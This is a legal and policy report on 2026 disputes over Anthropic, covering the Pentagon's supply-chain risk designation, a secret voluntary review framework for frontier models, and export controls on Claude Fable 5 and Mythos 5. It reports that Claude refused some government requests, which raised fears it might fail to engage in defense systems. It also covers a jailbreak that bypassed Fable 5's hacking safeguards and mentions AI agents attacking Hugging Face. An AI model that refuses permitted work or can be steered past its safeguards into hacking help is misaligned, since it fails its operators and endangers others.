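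The appeals court deferred more to the government. On April 8 it refused to pause the section 4713 designation while the case continued, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. On September 25, it upheld the designation 2–1.

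In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, based the decision largely on the word "manipulate". He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates its product's design and operation by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, even though it does so openly. The majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. That reading let Katsas treat Lin's decision on section 3252 as reasonable and still reach the opposite result, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

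The majority then found that the Pentagon had good reason to worry. Claude had refused government users' requests more than once, and the disagreement over the overseas operation had left officials unsure what it would do. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage".

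There is less evidence of past refusals than this suggests. The main example involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which in 2025 was using the ordinary commercial Claude rather than the version for national security agencies. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority's argument about training was stronger. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, even though the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could alter a deployed model.

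The majority also accepted that only exclusion would be enough, because checking every system that used Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. Hegseth could therefore choose a "clean break". Anthropic complained that the designation branded it a security threat. Katsas doubted that this had done much harm, since the company was reportedly worth more than $900 billion, and he thought canceling its contracts for the same reasons would have been just as damaging. Because the Pentagon needed to act quickly, it could hear Anthropic's objections afterward.

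The two courts interpreted much the same events differently on the free speech question. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument that the Pentagon kept expanding its business with Anthropic even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January on the dangers of AI weapons. It acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term, and Katsas concluded that the company lost its place in the supply chain because of that refusal.

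The sequence of events partly supports Katsas. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he tied it to the contract term. But newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, and Michael listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among his written reasons. The government also told Lin that the Pentagon would have worried about hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract said. If so, signing might not have protected Anthropic, and the contract term can't be the whole explanation.

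Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have read "otherwise manipulate" to cover only subversive or deceptive conduct, because the words before it are "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She argued that Congress was worried about threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that Anthropic had built its restrictions openly. Under the majority's reading, a contractor with a limit that the Pentagon dislikes must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Henderson did not reach the free-speech claim because she thought the statute did not authorize the designation.

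### Control as a risk, and safety limits as terms of sale

The Pentagon's case doesn't depend on Anthropic being malicious. Nobody can fully inspect how training has shaped a large model, and testers try only the situations they think of. A model that has learned to be cautious about violence might refuse a legitimate order in a case that no one tested. A promise that the current model can't change is also of limited use, because the Pentagon needs new versions to keep up with its rivals. Katsas said at the May hearing that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

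There is also a democratic argument, which is that voters can hold a president responsible for how the military fights but can't vote out a software company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Michael gave an example, saying that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is what they meant, the arrangement could fail badly in combat.

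Anthropic responds that a developer knows where its product is unreliable and should be able to sell it for some purposes and not others. The buyer sees the limits before signing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer argued in May that the government can decline to buy Claude if the model doesn't meet its needs. The government also conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so opacity doesn't set Anthropic apart.

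The government's argument is a good reason to keep Claude out of weapons, but a less convincing reason to ban it from all of the Pentagon's systems, including those where a refusal would be a minor nuisance. Ending Anthropic's contract would not have removed Claude from other companies' defense work, so the Pentagon had some reason to go further. But it could have named the uses in which a refusal would be dangerous and barred Claude only from those.

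The majority's reading of "manipulate" could also apply well beyond this dispute. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and other leading developers train their models to refuse similar requests. That training also changes what a model will do for a government user. Lawyers writing for the National Law Review warn that even ordinary software might qualify, because a vendor that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access. An agency would still have to show that an exclusion was necessary, but a developer that wants defense contracts now has a reason to build in fewer limits. Order 14319 is more lenient here because it lets developers keep ideological judgments that they disclose.

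### What contractors must do, and the request for a rehearing

Both rulings remain in force. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, but Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and with contractors on unrelated projects.

Contractors can't easily tell which uses the ban covers. A standard federal purchasing clause forbids companies to use banned products "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether that includes a payroll program that runs on Claude, or a general office tool used by staff who happen to work on a defense project. Defense contractors have received requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, and the National Law Review expects some contractors to drop the products entirely rather than work out which uses are allowed. Anthropic may therefore lose business that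 the Pentagon had no power to prohibit.

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or by the full appeals court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). It also challenged the ruling on free speech and the lack of notice before the designation. The administration opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

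Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and courts are often reluctant to overrule the military on security. If the full court declines, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

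## The June 2026 executive order and the unpublished review framework

In April 2026, while still fighting the Pentagon in court, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic said the model could exploit software vulnerabilities at an unprecedented pace. The announcement led the Trump administration, which had repealed Biden's AI rules, to write its own order on frontier models.

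### Mythos and the split in the administration

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, including banks and large technology companies, through a program called Project Glasswing. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before criminals had anything similar. No federal rule required Anthropic to do this, and the next company to build such a model might have been less careful.

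Soon after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about the model (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*). Bessent then led a push inside the administration for safeguards, especially for financial institutions. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, opposed him and wanted to leave developers alone, according to TAG24's *Trump calls off signing of AI executive order*. Trump's supporters outside government were also divided. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives wrote to Trump in May asking for mandatory testing of advanced models, which went further than anything the White House was drafting.

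### The order Trump would not sign

On May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

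The draft soon leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces it in full. The draft invited developers to give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 90 days. Gold and Holmes (2026) reported in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. Sacks was reportedly concerned that a voluntary review could later become compulsory, slow American companies and help China catch up, although the draft ruled out mandatory licensing.

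A 90-day review is long compared with the pace of model releases. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. If all six had gone through a 90-day review, officials could have been examining several at once, and each developer would have lost three months to any rival that skipped the review. With a 30-day review, officials would have had about two models to examine at a time.

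Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, without a ceremony. It is almost word for word the draft he had rejected 12 days earlier. The only important change is that a 90-day period was shortened to 30 days. Sacks accepted the new version, saying that companies could now take part without delaying their releases. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed the order, but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year".

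### What section 3 provides

Much of the order concerns the government's own computers. Agencies must strengthen their networks, and the Treasury Department must set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate how they search for software flaws and release patches. The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for hacking.

Section 3, the part that matters most to developers, gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days, until August 1, to create a test for dangerous models and a voluntary process for reviewing them. It gave only a consulting role to NIST, whose testing center already had agreements with the leading developers.

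Clause (a) requires officials to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well models can carry out cyber operations, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. This could mean that the director only sets the threshold, or also decides which models cross it. Hickok (2026) reads it the second way in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the order doesn't guarantee that a developer will see its own model's results.

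Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework under which developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect their trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. They can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses. The order does not define a trusted partner or set a deadline for officials to decide whether a model is covered.

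The order counts the 30 days back from when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many news reports, including O'Brien's on the signing and CBS News's in September, instead describe the period as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else.

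Suppose a developer gives the government a model on September 1 and shares it with banks and power companies on October 1. The 30 days have then passed, but the public might get the model on October 2, in December or never. The two readings give the same date if the developer skips the partner stage and releases the model to everyone at once. With a partner stage, the dates can be months apart, as with Mythos Preview. Selected organizations had been using it since April, and on the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic said it had added 150 more, still without a public release.

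Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a week and still meet the order's terms. The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner and gets the model before the other partners. This fits the White House's request in September that OpenAI and Anthropic hold new models back from British testers until American officials had finished.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 as the basis for a license, but section 5 of the order expressly preserves the powers they have under other laws, so the Commerce Department didn't need section 3 when it used export controls against Anthropic ten days later.

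Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 60 days or refused to approve a developer's choice of partners, the developer couldn't sue for a breach of the order. It could leave the program or look for another law that the officials had broken.

### Dangers outside the order

The order's test measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological virus more dangerous would not be covered unless it was also very good at hacking. Biden's 2023 order and Trump's own Action Plan both warned about biological weapons, but the June order doesn't mention them or loss of control. The government still tests some models for biological and chemical risks under separate agreements with developers.

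The narrow scope was deliberate. On the day of the signing, the White House posted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", because that would chill free speech and innovation. Officials also had more recent evidence about hacking than about other dangers, and the government can act on an early warning about it, for example by patching its systems. It is less clear what a bank or a water company could do in 30 days about a model with dangerous knowledge of virology.

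A model that a developer uses only internally can also escape review. The 30 days depend on a plan to share the model with partners, so a developer with no such plan has no date to count from. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in this position. The order refers to models "under development", so a developer could have asked for a review of such agents, but nothing in the order would have prompted one.

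*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) identifies another gap. Companies increasingly run many agents together, each with its own tools and access to data, and a group of agents might do damage that no test of a single model would predict.

### What is known about the framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the framework with selected companies and told them that the White House would not publish it. They also said they would hold a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

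Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The table compares these accounts with the published order.

| | Text of the order | Reports about the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
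| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Version to submit | Not specified | As close to public release as possible |
| Security during review | "Appropriate" protections | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Reviewers | The NSA director leads on the threshold | Officials from several parts of the administration |

The reported definition is narrower than the order's because it leaves out open models, but it may also be broader, since "national security risks" could include biological weapons as well as hacking. Axios' sources said that the framework does not clearly define those risks or "state-of-the-art", so a developer that has read it might still not be able to tell whether its model is covered.

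Submitting a nearly finished model makes the tests more realistic, since officials examine something close to what customers will use. But it leaves the developer less time to retrain the model if officials find a serious problem.

The companies won at least one point in the drafting. The White House agreed to let them keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without government interference during development, according to Politico reporting relayed in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

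Excluding open models is the hardest part to justify on security grounds. Because a developer can't recall published weights, a review before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. The framework reportedly says that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release, which would still allow reviews beforehand.

One reason for excluding open models is that the most capable ones are mostly Chinese, and their developers would not send them to the NSA. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The administration also wants American companies to publish open models that can compete with the Chinese ones. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thinks the exclusion could help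 Chinese companies too, because American developers of closed models would face reviews that their Chinese competitors avoid.

By early September, at least one developer, OpenAI, had publicly confirmed that it was taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Neither the companies nor the government has to announce a review or release its results.

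### The fight over the records

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on September 1 and asked the court to order faster processing (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In mid-September it narrowed the request to the framework, the terms of the Treasury-led clearinghouse (GOLD EAGLE), the identities of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the whole system.

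The government answered on October 30 that it would release nothing. The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. But the government also had to supply an index describing each record it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index, which covers 30 records totaling 60 pages:

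- The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- A draft executive order dated May 24 includes discussion of legal authority between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's legal advisers.
- The other 28 records, dated June 25 to September 17, are emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release.

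The 28 messages show how officials choose partners more clearly than the order does. Companies sent confidential customer lists to the National Cyber Director's office, and the government told the companies which organizations it had cleared. This began more than a month before the framework was finished. In practice, a company seems to propose names and wait for an answer, although the order describes the selection as a collaboration.

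The draft order's date shows that officials were working on it three days after Trump canceled the signing, so the White House had not abandoned the idea even though Sacks appeared to have won. The government cites this draft as its record on the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse, which suggests that it has no separate legal opinion on either, or at least that its search didn't find one.

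To justify withholding the framework, the government argues that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also cites a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the confidentiality of advice inside the executive branch. The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the White House official's response when Axios asked about publication in August. The official said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, though officials may have classified all or part of the framework separately.

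The exemption for internal advice usually protects discussion before a decision, so it fits the draft order better than it fits a finished framework that officials are already using. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by November 6.

### How much needs to be secret

There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. Hickok, who criticizes the order on other grounds, accepts that publishing the benchmark would help adversaries learn which attacks the government can and can't detect. Published test questions could also end up in training data. The names of trusted partners may need protection too, because criminals who wanted to steal access to a powerful hacking model could use them to choose targets.

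Semafor's *View* defends keeping the rest private as well. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the review is really meant to give the government a head start on new capabilities, for attack as well as defense. On this account, the framework resembles an intelligence arrangement more than a safety inspection, so comparisons with drug approval or car crash tests are misleading.

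If that is the purpose, a completed review shouldn't reassure the public much. A hospital that buys a model couldn't tell whether officials had found it safe, found a problem and kept quiet, or used the 30 days to study how the model could help them break into foreign networks.

De Mooy thinks the government could publish the rules without publishing the tests. Export controls have long worked this way. The government publishes the encryption strength or chip performance at which a product needs a license, but keeps its assessment methods secret. For AI, officials could publish which kinds of hacking ability trigger a review, how long the review can last and what decisions can follow, along with the number of models they examined each year. De Mooy also wants a rule that a developer may release its model when the review period ends, unless officials cite a specific legal power to stop the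 release.

This seems right for most of what a seven-page framework is likely to contain. Deadlines, confidentiality terms and the procedure for choosing partners would be of little use to a hacker. The threshold is harder to publish safely. Unlike encryption strength, which is a simple number, hacking ability is measured by a score on a test, and describing the score precisely in public would reveal something about the test. A general description, such as the ability to attack a well-defended network without human help, would be safer but would leave developers near the threshold unsure whether their models met it.

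More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. According to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, they argued that secrecy favors the largest developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could comment on the draft, while the White House left most smaller and open-source companies out of its briefings. A small company far below the threshold loses little by this, but one approaching it needs to know what security officials will expect. A cybersecurity firm that wants early access to its rivals' suppliers also needs to know how to become a trusted partner. Just Security notes that the law firm A&O Shearman was already advising clients in June to approach agencies "proactively" about this.

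### Favoritism and the missing penalty

Officials could also use this discretion to reward friends and punish critics. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but worried that the NSA director's power could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the hypothetical example of the government approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but refusing the Democratic National Committee.

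That example is hypothetical, and no evidence has emerged that officials have chosen partners for political reasons. But the worry is plausible, because a federal judge found in August that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Because the criteria and the list are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a refusal is fair, and the government can't show that its choices are sound even if they are.

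Other critics think the framework is too weak. It has no penalty for staying out, and Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that a company that takes part may release its model later than one that doesn't. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the problems. Companies that officials never briefed may not volunteer for a process they know nothing about. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the country can't regulate such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules", as Fortune (2026) reported.

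Officials circulated a draft order to create a more formal system, a self-regulatory organization for developers of state-of-the-art models, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thinks the existing arrangement is already more burdensome than Biden's. He and the critics who call it toothless are looking at different things. The order itself puts almost no pressure on developers to take part, but the government has other ways to do so, and it used one of them on Anthropic in June 2026.

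## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic and releases delayed at the government's request

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it refused, and it shut both models off for everyone that night. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its own new model at the government's request, but said it was cooperating by choice.

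### From launch to shutdown and back

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

The Commerce letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The law firm Spencer Fane estimates that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

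The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg and Reuters saw copies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed an individual license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's report, reprinted in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Reuters report in Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what created the risk.

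More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration on June 14 to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials the next day. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick 12 questions about the letter's legal and factual basis.

Lutnick eased the restrictions in a second letter on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's main terms. Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees could use the model again. Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it had stronger safeguards, presumably because Anthropic sold it to anyone but offered Mythos 5 only to organizations it knew. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

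The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1. The public had used it for three days before losing access for almost 19 days. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organizations and said it was still coordinating with the government to add others. Officials therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 after the controls ended.

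### The disputed jailbreak

Anthropic and the administration agree that the episode began when Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and the government learned of it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

David Sacks and Anthropic disagree about how much the discovery mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. The Amazon report also demonstrated one attack, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce.

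The government could have had a reason to act even if Anthropic is right about these results. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two ways of deciding when to control a model. Officials can ask how much the model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, which is how Anthropic defended Fable 5. Or they can restrict any model with a sensitive ability, on the grounds that nobody can take the ability back once it has spread. Hoefer thinks the second approach has more merit than its critics admit, but almost every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive. The government has not published a standard showing which approach it took.

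The case for restricting Fable 5 also depends on whether the Amazon technique could have led to more serious attacks, and the government has not released its evidence. In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks". According to S&P Global (2026), he said that CAISI, the department's model-testing center, did its assessment work. Anthropic says CAISI tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's technical experts had a higher opinion of the safeguards than Lutnick did.

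Several other parts of the story rest on accounts that nobody has fully confirmed.

| Claim | Who made it | What others have said |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House | The Wall Street Journal | Kessler would not confirm or deny it |
| Officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5 before sending the letter, and it refused | Sacks | Anthropic's public timeline mentions no such request |
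| The government had approved Fable 5's release | An unnamed person close to Anthropic | The White House later said, about OpenAI, that it grants no such permission |
| A group linked to China had gained access to Mythos | A single source | Anthropic says officials never raised this |
| The models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defenses | An unnamed official | The government lifted the controls within three weeks |

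To get Fable 5 back on the market, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of hacking. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless programming work more often than before. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, an older model.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to help with the tests. It promised to report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, provide computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry-wide standard. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of June 30 lists three commitments: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current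 and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

In June there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. A widely known technique that adds nothing to what other models can do would score low on the first measure and high on the last. These scores would give officials a more consistent basis for action, but the companies would be writing the scale used to judge their own products.

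### How a letter can require a license

BIS normally publishes a list of the types of products under export controls, and companies check whether theirs are on it. BIS can also send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a license, and the requirement takes effect immediately.

BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. BIS can send them quickly, partly because fewer agencies have to agree. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but Kessler testified that BIS doesn't need their formal approval to send a letter, and that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review.

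Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a license for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will get it. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

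Neither provision clearly supports a restriction this broad. The regulation covers a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick barred Canadians as well as Russians. The government could argue that a restriction on two or three countries would be easy to evade because spies lie about where they are. That is a fair point about anonymous customers, but it doesn't justify barring Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company knew. Lutnick exempted those employees two weeks later.

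The four House members asked in their letter, Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believe the statute requires before officials identify an emerging technology. They also asked on what basis Commerce could skip that process.

### Employees, customers and the meaning of "export"

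Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if Anthropic gives a French engineer in San Francisco a copy of a controlled model's weights, that counts as an export to France. The rule exists because people can take what they learn back to their home countries. It doesn't apply to lawful permanent residents of the United States.

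The rule is easiest to apply to employees who handle the weights. Rozenshtein points out that enforcing it could keep researchers from fixing the weaknesses that worried the government. The rule also wouldn't affect ordinary customers, who send questions to a model running on Anthropic's computers and receive only its answers, never the weights.

To restrict customers, Commerce needs to show that something else is being exported, and it could argue that the models' answers are exports. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and an answer containing part of a hacking tool might qualify. But Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify any item that the models would help someone make or use, and he restricted the models as a whole, regardless of what users asked. Most answers from Fable 5 have nothing to do with hacking, so the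 government would have to argue that the safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest, which Anthropic disputes.

Commerce could also argue that access itself is an export, and Lutnick's letter seems to treat it that way. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website in June, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the customer didn't receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that House members thought BIS lacked it.

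The government's best reply is that providing access to a model gradually releases the technology if enough of the model's answers can transfer its abilities to another model. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities this way.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with how ordinary software is treated. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that it can run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but giving object code to a foreigner in the United States isn't a deemed export. BIS has also said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make each customer's access an export. The comparison isn't perfect,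 because distillation can be cheap and effective, but it supports restricting suspicious mass querying far better than it supports a ban that stops a foreign nurse from asking for help with an email.

Mayer Brown warns that the government's theory could affect companies well outside frontier AI. If remote access is an export, BIS could require a license for many cloud services with foreign customers, including security products that look for software flaws. On a narrower reading, BIS meant only to stop these two models from producing dangerous output.

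### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule, from the end of Biden's presidency. BIS released it as an interim final rule on January 13, 2025, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025). Most of the debate over it concerned limits on how many advanced chips each country could buy, but it also created the first American export controls on model weights.

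Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the rule required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations anywhere in the world. Biden had used the same threshold for reporting. The rule exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models weaker than the best open one, since controlling those closed models would have kept little from an adversary. This public rule from the Biden administration therefore included the kind of comparison with existing models that Anthropic wanted in June 2026.

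The rule covered copies of a model's weights, so it would have allowed a developer to keep answering foreign customers' questions from its own servers. It is therefore a good precedent for government control of weights, but not for government control of a chatbot's answers.

BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown refers only to a policy of non-enforcement. If the entry for model weights is still in the regulations, a future administration could enforce it more easily than it could write a new one.

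The administration restricted two models without a published threshold, thirteen months after dropping a rule that had one. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could in future use a temporary category on the BIS control list, meant for items not yet classified, to announce which technical abilities require a license. Every developer would then know about the requirement, without BIS having to design a permanent system first.

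### Challenging the letter in court

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23, it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the directive, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. The same arguments would arise if Commerce sent a similar letter to another developer.

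**Statutory authority.** Legion argues that the directive exceeds the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The old advisory opinions and the treatment of object code support that argument as it applies to customers. But the case is harder to win than this suggests, because Congress exempted export controls from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that people usually use to challenge agencies. A plaintiff can still argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers, but in 2025 the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The government would say that it had at most misread a broad statute, and a judge could agree with the plaintiff about the meaning of "export" and still dismiss the case.

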